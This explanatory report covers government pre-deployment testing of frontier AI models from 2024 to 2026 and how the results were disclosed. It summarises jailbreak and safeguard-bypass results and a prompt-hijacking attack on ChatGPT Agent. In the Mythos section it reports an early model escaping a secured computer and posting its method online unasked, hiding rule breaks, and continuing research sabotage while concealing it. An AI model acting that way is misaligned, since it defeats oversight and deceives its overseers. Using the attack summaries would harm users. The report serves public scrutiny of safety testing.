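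The US results were similar. Without an attack, 98% of Sonnet's responses to harmful requests got the lowest possible mark for helpfulness. Under each of four attacks, at least half got one of the top two marks. The grader was an unreleased version of Sonnet that Anthropic had trained to be helpful without refusing. The institutes mention this version only as a grader, so readers cannot tell whether anyone tested its capabilities.

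One public attack that had worked on 53% of requests to Anthropic's June model worked on 19% of requests to the upgraded model, but another attack worked better than before. The UK institute concluded that the safeguards "would not reliably prevent determined actors" from getting answers to malicious queries. Both institutes said this finding was consistent with earlier research on other companies' models.

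In most of these tests, the UK institute checked whether the model complied but not whether its answer was correct, so a confident but useless recipe would count as a success for the attacker. The numbers show that the safeguards were weak, but they don't measure how much dangerous help the model could give once the safeguards were bypassed. The unpublished British biology results might have helped show this.

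The institutes published how well attacks such as "Known Attack #1" worked and on which model, but withheld the exact prompts. The Seoul commitments seem to call for dividing the information this way.

The o1 report has no section on safeguards. OpenAI had supplied an early version that lacked some of the protections planned for release, so testing its filters might have revealed little about the public product. But the only safeguard results in the two reports are for Sonnet, whose safeguards government testers repeatedly broke. Anthropic may have looked worse than OpenAI because testers examined its model more thoroughly.

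### Limits and loose ends

In both reports, the institutes warn readers not to treat the results as an indication of whether a model is "safe or appropriate for release". They tested a narrow set of subjects in a short time, using methods that were still changing. They also spent much less on running the models than it would have cost to pay people for the same work, so a determined user might get the models to do more than the testers did.

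The early version of o1 had trouble using software tools and formatting its output. Staff adjusted their programs to help it recover from errors and reran the full set of tests, but they warned that a better-tuned version might score higher. These problems may have lowered its scores considerably, since o1 succeeded 24% of the time on tasks involving unreliable tools, compared with 73% for the older o1-preview. The UK institute wrote that it could not assess the upper limit of o1's cyber abilities.

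In the o1 report, the summary of the UK cyber tests gives o1 a score of 46% at apprentice level, the same as the best comparison model, but the results section gives 36%. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, the plain-language summary of the report, also gives 36%, so the 46% is probably a mistake.

The upgraded Sonnet's scores changed between the two reports, although the model was already on sale. Its apprentice-level score rose from 36% to 46%, on 13 puzzles instead of 14. Its score on the US machine-learning tasks fell from 57% to 49% after the testers changed the number of attempts and the limits on each one. Changes in test design over one month moved Sonnet's scores by about as much as the gaps between rival models.

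### Four weeks and thirteen days

Anthropic released the upgraded Sonnet on 22 October 2024, 28 days before the institutes published their report. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, 13 days before the second report. Both companies had received the initial findings before releasing their models.

On release day, the public knew only that tests had taken place. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* mentioned the joint testing of Sonnet, and OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) stated that the institutes had evaluated a version of o1, "not included in this report". Nobody outside the companies and governments could use the joint reports to decide whether to adopt either model at launch, or to object before it went on sale.

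The delay may reflect the time two governments needed to agree on a long technical text, rather than a decision to hold back the results. But the UK institute writes and reviews a draft of its report before it receives a model, because time is short, and the companies had the initial findings within the testing window. It seems the institutes could have published a two-page summary on release day and the details later. They have not explained the timing.

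The two reports did not disclose what Anthropic or OpenAI did with the findings. According to TIME, the UK institute often keeps such information private. Anthropic might have fixed something in the days before release, or judged the weaknesses normal for the industry and gone ahead.

### Later reports on American models

In the Sonnet report, the institutes said they planned more extensive tests after release. They do not appear to have published a joint account of any such tests. The AI Security Institute's list of publications up to late October 2026 has no third joint pre-deployment report on an American model. The two bodies published together again in July 2026, but on Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The US institute does not appear to have issued a comparable report by itself on an American model.

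The UK institute has continued alone, with reports each covering one subject rather than the range covered in the 2024 reports. It has published results on the behaviour of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and unsanctioned attacks by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulations.

Publication has sometimes been faster. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the UK institute released its findings on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model. Anthropic had not made that model public. GPT-5.5 followed the older pattern, as the model was already generally available when the institute's evaluation appeared on 30 April 2026 (Willison, 2026).

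The 2024 scores are now out of date. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. It also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 then became the second model to finish that attack, on a network without active defences, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The percentages are not strictly comparable with those from 2024 because the later tests gave models far more computation per attempt, but models had plainly progressed from struggling with apprentice-level work to doing much of the work of an expert.

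### Who could have used them

NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* was the best source for a lay reader, because it is short and states clearly that testers got around the safeguards in most cases. It is less clear what that reader should have done next. They could have formed an opinion or written to a representative, but switching to another chatbot would not have protected anyone, since the people at risk from a model that helps criminals are mostly not its customers. The institutes also warned against using their comparisons to choose a product.

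Most people who heard of the findings would have done so through the press, which left out some of the uncertainty. TIME reported that Claude was better than any other model the institutes had tested at software engineering tasks that might speed up AI research. The averages are consistent with that claim, but the UK institute's software score was two points above the previous version's, and the US institute's larger difference was not statistically significant.

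Security professionals could do more with the reports. They could rerun the public puzzles on the released models and check the results. A company building an agent on Sonnet had good reason to add its own controls, since a simple template was enough to redirect the model to harmful tasks. The o1 report also warned that o1-preview could tell a user which hacking techniques might trigger security alerts and how to avoid triggering them, and the testers thought o1 probably could too. Neither report contains advice for defenders, whereas the 2026 report on Mythos Preview ends with some. A company that adopted Sonnet on its first day would have been running it for four weeks before either report was published.

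The Sonnet report gave legislators a named, dated result from two governments, along with the method used, which is a much better basis for a hearing than a company's own assurances. A committee could have asked Anthropic why an attack built for its June model still worked in October, and what it had changed after hearing from the testers. Advocates saw this opportunity, and Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* cited the biology and safeguard results as "significant shortcomings" and as evidence of the US institute's value.

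The reports were less help in deciding what the law should require. They set no thresholds for unacceptable capabilities or safeguard failures, and the UK institute had only begun work on such thresholds. The Sonnet report offered legislators little support for arguing that the model should have stayed off the market, but the institutes also expressly declined to conclude that it was safe.

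## Results published by companies or without model names, 2024 to early 2026

Between early 2024 and early 2026, most of the results the public saw from the institutes' tests either left out the models' names or were published by the companies that made them. The joint reports of late 2024, in which two governments named a model and published its scores, were unusual.

### Five models named after colours

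The UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) published its first test results in May 2024, just before the Seoul summit. It had tested five language models that the public was already using, and it called them Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow in its report. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) pointed out that outsiders knew neither the models' real names nor whether AISI had tested the latest versions.

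In chemistry and biology, the testers asked the models more than 600 questions written by experts. Most models did about as well as people with PhDs or similar experience, who could search the web and spend up to an hour on each question. In hacking, the best models solved more than half of 83 puzzles meant for high-school students but made no progress on most kinds of university-level puzzle. Purple and Blue completed 20–40% of the software tasks that would take an expert less than an hour. No model finished any of the longer tasks.

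The results on safeguards were worse. The institute tested four of the models, and under a basic attack all four complied with almost every harmful question at least once in five tries. Green complied with up to 28% of the institute's own harmful questions without any attack. The attacks barely lowered the models' accuracy on related harmless questions, so the harmful answers may well have been correct.

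A company choosing a chatbot that month had reason to avoid Green but no way to tell which product it was. Green's developer knew, because the institute gave each developer detailed findings on its own model. Outsiders could not check whether that developer fixed the problem, since they did not know which model to retest. The institute could have named the model while keeping its attacks secret. Publishing the name might have pointed criminals to an easy target, but anyone could discover Green's weakness by asking it a few harmful questions.

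Each model kept the same colour throughout, so readers could still compare its results across tests. Green, for example, was the most compliant model without an attack and the weakest of the three that the institute tested on software tasks.

None of this was pre-deployment testing, although the institute had begun that too. AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024), published alongside the results, mentions a test of a frontier model before its release. It doesn't name the model or give any findings, but says more will follow "in due course". Government Technology's *UK AI Safety Institute to expand to San Francisco* reports that the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said the May results marked the first time it had "been able to share some details" of its testing with the public.

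### More than 30 models and no names

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, pools two years of tests on more than 30 models. Scores rose quickly in every field where the institute tested for dangerous capabilities.

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Success on apprentice-level cyber tasks | under 9% (late 2023) | 50% (2025) |
| Length of cyber task that models complete half the time | under 10 minutes (early 2023) | over an hour (mid-2025) |
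| Success on software tasks that take a person at least an hour | under 5% (late 2023) | over 40% (mid-2025) |
| Success on simplified self-replication tasks | under 5% (early 2023) | over 60% (summer 2025) |
| Open-ended biology questions, compared with PhD-level experts | 40% below (2022) | 60% above (2025) |

In 2025 the institute tested the first model that could complete any of its expert-level cyber tasks, which usually require more than ten years' experience. One of its biology studies compared non-experts who used AI with a group that had only the internet. The AI users had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory plan for recovering a virus (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The institute also searched over 2,700 records of past tests and found no model reasoning openly about deliberately underperforming.

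The report does not name any model or company. The institute says this is because it wanted to illustrate broad trends, not compare products. It also withholds details of its riskier tests to prevent misuse, but does not give that as a reason for leaving out the names.

Some readers don't need the model names. A minister deciding how much to spend on cyber defence mainly needs to know how fast attackers' tools are improving, which is clearer from pooled results than from a report on any single model.

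The missing names matter more in the findings on safeguards. For every system it tested, the institute found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method of attack that works across many harmful requests. But some recent systems could be broken with basic attacks that anyone can find, while others took specialists many hours. The institute attributes this difference mostly to how much work each company had done on its defences and which of its products it had chosen to defend. Some developers were therefore protecting the public much less well than their competitors had shown to be possible. The public could not find out which ones, so customers could not reward careful companies or put pressure on careless ones.

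Leaving out model names can also make results hard to interpret. The institute compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to break the biology safeguards of the earlier one and more than seven hours to break those of the later one, about 40 times as long. The UK government described this as an improvement "between model generations". That description is fair if both systems came from the same company. Otherwise, the difference may mostly reflect how well each company protected its system, since the institute found large gaps even between systems released at about the same time.

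A reader who correctly guessed which models these were still might not know whether the results applied to the products on sale. The institute tested some models before release, or with safeguards that differed from those on the public version, and the report mentions this only as a general caution.

The public may have gained other information in exchange for the model names. The UK institute withheld all its biology findings from the two joint reports of 2024, whereas the Trends Report contains biology scores, comparisons with human experts and the virus study. Leaving out the names could be a reasonable trade-off if companies or security officials will accept the publication of such results only when nobody can connect them to a product. The Trends Report does not explain whether the institute faced that choice.

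The institute did not have a general rule against naming models. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, from November 2025, named three of Anthropic's Claude models, including a pre-release version of Opus 4.5. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether these three models and OpenAI's GPT-5 would sabotage safety research when working as research assistants inside an AI company. The comparison was uneven because the testers saw the full written reasoning of Anthropic's models but not that of GPT-5.

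### What companies put in their system cards

A system card names the model, but the developer writes it and decides what to include. The documents Anthropic and OpenAI published with the upgraded Sonnet and o1 in 2024 mentioned the institutes' tests but gave no results.

OpenAI went further in July 2025 with ChatGPT Agent, a chatbot that can browse the web and operate a computer for the user. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes the government testing in one paragraph of about 190 words. The institutes attacked the safeguards meant to stop the product from giving dangerous help with biology. Over four rounds of attack and repair, they found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of the product, and OpenAI patched all seven.

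OpenAI published this adverse, quantified finding without waiting for either government to do so. But the paragraph omits how long each attack took to find and what kind of information got through. OpenAI also wrote that it would share the updated system with the testers for further testing, so when the card came out, the institutes had apparently not yet confirmed that the repaired defences worked.

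The only overall judgement in the paragraph is OpenAI's, which describes the UK institute's investigations as "thorough and instructive". The institute's opinion of OpenAI's safeguards does not appear. The card reports more of the views of FAR.AI, a research organisation that tested the same product for 40 hours over two weeks and found three partial weaknesses. It includes FAR.AI's criticism that the safeguards relied heavily on one kind of monitoring, which made it a potential "single point of failure", and FAR.AI's conclusion that the product resisted biological attacks better than comparable models.

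The August 2025 card for GPT-5 describes outside testing in detail. OpenAI reported that the model had solved 17 of 18 easy hacking challenges set by the security company Pattern Labs, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. It also described at length a three-week evaluation by METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, and referred readers to METR's full report. METR judged several dangers unlikely, including that the model could copy itself and survive outside human control. METR also noted that if it had found significant risks, the best time to deal with them would already have passed.

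By April 2026, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 had a separate heading for biology evaluations by the US institute, next to one for the nonprofit SecureBio. The US institute does not appear to have published its own report on any American model since the two joint reports, so anyone who wants its findings on a later American model has to look in the company's document.

Google disclosed much less about Gemini 2.5 Pro. The first version of its model card, in April 2025, did not mention outside testing, according to PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*. Twelve days later Google added a reference to "third-party external testers" but did not name them. Anthropic names both institutes and METR as outside testers in a general statement on its voluntary commitments, but the statement does not link them to particular models.

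The published terms of the access agreements do not require a company to disclose what an institute finds, so differences between system cards partly reflect how open each company is. A reader who compared only these passages might think worse of OpenAI, which disclosed seven successful attacks, than of Google, which disclosed none.

### Flaws found and repaired

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of what the institutes had found in its products and what the company had done about it. These accounts are more detailed than the ChatGPT Agent system card and cover work both before and after release.

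OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the clearest case. Testers at CAISI, the US institute, had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped them learn how it worked, and they attacked the finished product after its release in July. They found two security flaws. At first they thought neither was useful to an attacker, because other protections stood in the way. They then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the AI model itself, and the combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on websites the user had logged into. The testers reported the problem to OpenAI, which fixed it within one business day.

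The UK institute's slower, broader work with OpenAI began in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, with meetings about once a week. OpenAI gave the testers versions of its models with some protections removed and unreleased prototypes of its safeguards. It also let them read the written reasoning of the AI systems that monitor conversations for dangerous biology, and it turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. In response, OpenAI changed the product, corrected how it enforced its rules and retrained some filters.

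By the end of this period, finding a universal attack took sophisticated methods and set off many warnings. An outsider who tried would probably have lost their account before succeeding. OpenAI reports that the UK institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger than when the work began.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that look for attempts to get harmful help from a model. The institutes tested several versions, including some before the release of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They could see the filters' scores during testing, so they could tell whether an attack was getting closer to success. They found several ways to mislead the filters or disguise harmful content from them. Anthropic patched some of these weaknesses individually. In one case it restructured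 its safeguards because it decided that fixing a single attack would leave similar ones open. It was still working on its response to the most recent attack, which the testers had developed with an automated system.

These accounts are the best evidence from the period that private disclosure can reduce risk. They connect specific findings to specific repairs, and both companies gave the testers access that few outside researchers could expect. If the US institute had published its attack on ChatGPT Agent before the repair, criminals could have used it against customers. The people whose accounts were at risk got better protection without having to read a report or know that the institute existed.

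Still, nearly everything in the accounts comes from the companies. UK AISI's post, *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, is a few paragraphs long, contains no findings and refers readers to the two companies' websites. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) does the same in three paragraphs. Both institutes endorsed the companies' posts, which gives some assurance that the posts are accurate, but neither added any detail that a company had left out.

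The companies also chose which examples to publish. Neither company describes a reported weakness that it decided not to fix, or a repair that later failed. OpenAI does not say whether anyone had exploited the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent before the testers found them, though customers who used the product in July might want to know. Three months later, the UK institute wrote in the Trends Report that it had found universal jailbreaks for every system tested to date. The repairs seem to have made attacks take more time and resources, but attacks are still possible.

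In conventional software security, researchers who find a flaw often report it privately but set a deadline, after which they publish it whether or not the company has fixed it. This limits the company's control over bad news. The AI Security Institute had published a post on adapting vulnerability disclosure to AI safeguards earlier that September. But no public text of an access agreement contains such a deadline, and a company that ignored a report would not obviously risk having the flaw published.

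### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

An institute can help fix a model before release only if the company shares it in time. Google did not share Gemini 2.5 Pro in time, and it took more than five months for this to become public.

Google released the model on 25 March 2025 and soon offered it to all of its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions, without publishing a model card. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that the model had been tested before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but did not answer questions about whether the UK or US institute had tested it. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) noted that this silence might itself break Google's promise in Seoul to explain how governments take part in assessing its models.

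Google said the card was missing because the release was "experimental". Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product, told TechCrunch on 3 April that the company used such releases to collect feedback and would publish the safety results when the model was ready for full launch. Google published the first card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety tests. On 28 April it added a more detailed 17-page document. According to TIME, the document reported "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking.

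On 29 August, the campaign group PauseAI published a letter in which 60 parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, reports that the signatories wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish safety reports on a fixed schedule, and name the government bodies and other outsiders that tested each model, with the test dates.

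Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its commitments. It said its models go through rigorous checks "as part of our development process", including by the UK institute, and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". The company added only in answer to TIME that the institute had received the model after 25 March. It also named three private testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

The parliamentarians' definition of deployment is better because people using the experimental version in March were exposed to whatever risks it carried, and the label "experimental" did not reduce them. Google could argue that the model was still in development then, since it released the final version later. By that definition, the institute may well have seen the model before launch.

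The Seoul commitments call for public reporting but set no deadline, so Google could claim that publishing the card late still complied. It has a weaker defence on the commitment to explain how governments were involved, "if at all". Google could have met that commitment in April by stating that the UK institute had not tested the model before release. PauseAI similarly accuses Google of violating the spirit of its commitment on risk assessment but "explicitly" violating the one on government involvement.

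The UK institute must have known all along that it had not received Gemini 2.5 Pro before release, but the public learned this from Google, through a journalist. In its published replies, Google did not say whether the US institute had tested the model at all, even though the Seoul text specifically names a company's home government as a recipient of privately shared information.

Other companies besides Google also published late or not at all. OpenAI took 22 days to publish a safety report on its Deep Research tool, and xAI had not published one for Grok 4 by the time of the letter, more than a month after the model's release. PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, told TIME that the group had focused on Google because DeepMind was nearby in London.

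### The question in Parliament

A written parliamentary question of 2 January 2026 asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had let the UK institute test their latest models before release. This kind of information had been missing in the earlier Gemini case. The question assumed that Google DeepMind had given the institute such access to its newer model, Gemini 3.

In a written answer on 14 January, the AI minister declined to give a "running commentary" on the models being tested or those the government had access to. He cited "commercial and security sensitivities" and added that the institute aims to publish results where these allow.

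The question asked only for a yes or no on each company, about models that were already public, and it is hard to see how an attacker could use the answer. There are better reasons for not discussing a model that is still secret, since confirming a test could reveal that the model exists and will launch soon. Here, an answer would have embarrassed any company that had withheld its model, and the government might have worried about losing that company's cooperation on the next one.

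Companies were free to disclose the same facts themselves. OpenAI had announced that the institutes had early access to ChatGPT Agent, and Anthropic had announced that they tested safeguards on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. The minister's answer left each developer to decide whether Parliament would find out about its models. A month earlier, the UK government had said it was publishing the Trends Report partly to strengthen transparency. The report put the number of models the institute had tested at more than 30, but members of Parliament could not find out from the minister whether any other company had done what Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

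## Claude Mythos and Fable 5: testing a model the public could not use

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the general public, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The UK institute then published test results for the model, three months after the AI minister had declined to tell Parliament which companies had let the institute test their models. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model of the same class with stronger safeguards. Three days later, the US government issued an order that took it off the market.

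### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. The company first spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage its internal systems, which it had not done for any earlier model, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). In later tests, the model found "zero-days" (flaws unknown to the software's developers) in major operating systems and web browsers, and could exploit them without human help.

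Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the public announcement, reports thousands of these flaws and describes a few that maintainers had already fixed. One had gone unfixed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. For many of the flaws still awaiting repair, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash. This digital fingerprint hides the details from attackers but will later let anyone confirm what the company knew in April and hold it to account.

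Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to 11 named partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it only for cybersecurity, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. Some partners had received the model several weeks earlier.

Anthropic noted that its own safety policy did not require it to hold the model back, and neither institute had the power to block a release. The company had been discussing the model's cyber abilities with US officials, but it presents the decision to withhold the model as its own.

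A company that calls its product too dangerous to sell is also advertising its capability, so independent evidence mattered. In April the best such evidence came from the UK institute. Epoch AI, a research group, later concluded from a combined index of cyber tests that Mythos Preview was a big jump in the ability to exploit flaws.

### The British evaluation

One of the institute's two kinds of test was a set of hacking puzzles like those in the 2024 joint reports. On the harder puzzles, Mythos had five attempts of up to 50 million tokens each (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Its 73% success rate at expert level is an average over attempts, a stricter measure than the British scores of 2024, which counted the best of ten attempts.

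The other test used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step. The institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete its corporate range, "The Last Ones", whose 32 steps run from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. Mythos had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. It completed the range in three of them and averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos failed to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial site. But it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure is weak evidence of how it would handle industrial equipment.

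UK AISI's testers had told the model to attack and given it access to the network. The ranges had no defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos could attack at least small, weakly defended business networks once someone had given it access, but said it could not be sure whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. The model was still improving when it reached the token limit, so an attacker with more time and money might have got further.

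The findings were soon out of date. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that in May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the corporate range in six of ten attempts and the industrial range in three. A test result for a named model is less useful when the company keeps improving the model under the same name.

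Unlike the models of 2024, Mythos was available only to outsiders Anthropic had selected, so everyone else could not rerun the tests and had to trust the institute's account. The institute's April post reported only cyber results and gave no dates for the testing.

### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic published a system card of more than 240 pages for Claude Mythos, which was not on general sale. The card reports that Mythos solved all 35 of the Cybench puzzles that Anthropic ran, on all ten attempts. OpenAI's o1 had solved fewer than half of the full set in late 2024. On a larger test in which models try to reproduce known flaws in real software, Mythos scored 83%, against 67% for Opus 4.6.

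Anthropic also reported behaviour that reflected poorly on the model. During one test, a simulated user told an early version to escape from a secured computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. It did both, and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure public websites. In fewer than 0.001% of interactions, early versions broke a rule and appeared to hide it. Anthropic had seen no clear case of such concealment in the final version.

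The card is less informative about government testing. Anthropic names several private testers, including METR and Epoch AI, but refers to the public bodies only as "government organizations". It also reports outside results without saying who produced them. In one set, the model was the first to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network but failed on an industrial range. These are almost certainly the UK institute's findings, although Anthropic put the human time for the corporate attack at "over 10 hours" rather than the institute's 20.

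Another unattributed set concerns sabotage of AI safety research, and its method closely resembles the one the UK institute had used on earlier Claude models. Mythos never began sabotaging research unprompted. When testers placed it partway through a sabotage attempt, an early version carried on 12% of the time and a later one 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6. In 65% of the cases where Mythos carried on, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6, its output did not match its written reasoning, which suggests concealment.

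Readers of these results knew which model was tested but not who tested it, which makes it harder to ask the tester whether the company's summary is fair. In the Trends Report, readers knew the tester but not the model.

### What the US institute did

The US institute was testing Mythos while federal agencies were not supposed to be using Anthropic's products. In February Anthropic had refused to remove safeguards that prevented the use of its AI for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Trump administration ordered all agencies to stop using the company's technology (O'Brien and Toropin, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). The Pentagon also declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label it had previously used for foreign firms. A judge blocked that designation in March (Insurance Journal, *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic’s Mythos to Audit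 Government Code*, 2026), but the litigation continued.

Reuters' *Federal agencies skirt Trump’s Anthropic ban to test its advanced AI model* (2026) relays a Politico report of 14 April that the US institute was actively testing Mythos's hacking ability. Neither the institute nor Anthropic appears to have published what those tests found. A chart in NIST's later report on the Chinese model Kimi K3 combines the results of frontier American models into a trendline, which does not show how Mythos itself performed. In June, officials told the institute to pause its public reports, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

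Two governments tested the same model in the same weeks. One published its cyber findings within six days, while the public learned only from the press that the other was testing the model.

### Who knew what in April

Anthropic's partners were best placed to protect themselves. They didn't need a government report, because they could run the model on their own code and fix the flaws it found before criminals had anything comparable.

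Access within the US government was uneven. The National Security Agency was using Mythos despite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect banks, power plants and other essential services, was not using it. Anthropic had briefed CISA on what the model could do, but the briefing did not let the agency use the model to search for flaws in the systems it is responsible for. CISA had also lost more than a third of its staff. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that other agencies also wanted the model and that the White House was negotiating terms with Anthropic. Staff on at least three congressional committees had held or requested briefings.

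Everyone else had the system card, the announcement and, from 13 April, the British results. From these, a hospital's IT staff could learn that a model existed that could take over a poorly defended network, and that others would probably follow. The UK institute advised organisations to install security updates, control access, configure systems securely and keep logs. This was sound advice, but security agencies recommend the same steps without any AI test. The staff could not learn which of the thousands of flaws affected their equipment until someone had fixed them.

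Most of that secrecy is easy to defend, since publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers first. Anthropic's choice of which organisations got help early is harder to defend. It had good reasons to favour critical software, but a regional hospital or water company had no public procedure for asking to join or for appealing. The public had no part in deciding whom to protect first, even though it knew more about Mythos than about many models on sale.

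### Fable 5 and the export-control order

On 9 June Anthropic released a single newer model in two versions. It provided Mythos 5, with its cyber safeguards lifted, to the Glasswing partners and put Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, on general sale. Smaller AI systems called classifiers monitored each conversation with Fable 5 and passed most requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8.

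At launch, Anthropic said outside hackers competing for rewards had spent more than 1,000 hours attacking these safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, the most serious kind of failure. Anthropic released the model while disclosing that the UK institute had "made progress towards one" in a brief period of testing.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order used export controls, which restrict the transfer of goods and technology to foreigners. Fortune (2026) reported that the order included Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

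The government cited national security but gave no specifics in its letter, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards. A White House spokesman quoted in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) defended the administration's approach in general terms, saying it balanced innovation against national security. The research firm Gartner said the suspension was the first time a government had blocked an AI model that customers were already using.

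The tip had come from Amazon, a Glasswing partner, whose researchers had found that a certain way of prompting Fable 5 got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took concerns to the White House. According to PBS, the president agreed to act, and the restrictions followed.

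Anthropic complied but argued that the finding was minor. The method was essentially to ask the model to read software and fix its faults, which defenders do every day. In later tests, Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that all eight it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The company said that no frontier developer could release anything new if a narrow bypass were enough to recall a product.

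That argument is persuasive if Anthropic has described the evidence fairly. But the company had a lot of revenue at stake, and most of the public detail about the Amazon report comes from Anthropic. Outsiders cannot tell whether officials misread a routine result or had an undisclosed reason for concern.

### How access returned

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), but the classifier also interrupts harmless programming work more often. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) says this followed a Commerce Department review of national security concerns. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

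Anthropic wrote that the US institute's researchers had tested the safeguards from before and after the repair and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards on a product that the government had just forced off the market. Both positions can be reasonable, since strong safeguards may still have a flaw worth fixing. But the public knows the testers' opinion only through Anthropic, the company they were testing.

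Anthropic also promised to give government officials earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with government testers, supply computing power, and report significant jailbreaks quickly. None of these promises covers publishing what the testers find.

### Acting on private knowledge

Defenders of private testing can argue that an institute does not need powers of its own if it can pass what it learns to a part of the state that has them. The Fable 5 order is the best evidence so far for this argument. The US institute cannot restrict exports, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which can. The order removed a leading model from the market within hours, without anyone having to publish the technique, and Anthropic repaired the weakness in under three weeks. Voters and customers could hardly have achieved that with a published report.

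The defence requires the state to act on what its testers learn, but the order, as reported, rested on something Amazon had learned. US government testers had helped attack Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and no known restriction resulted. The UK institute's progress towards a universal jailbreak led to no visible government action either. Anthropic ranks a universal jailbreak as the most serious kind and the Amazon technique among the mildest. Anthropic has an interest in that ranking, and the UK institute's progress fell short of an actual jailbreak, but the episode gives little reason to think that a worrying test result leads to action. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* goes further, arguing that American vetting of AI models has little influence over outcomes.

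Export controls are also poorly suited to this danger. They restrict access by nationality, but the worry was that anyone, including an American criminal, might use the model to break into computers. The order protected people from misuse by Americans only because Anthropic could not tell which of its users were American. A company that verified its users' nationality could have kept selling to Americans without fixing the weakness.

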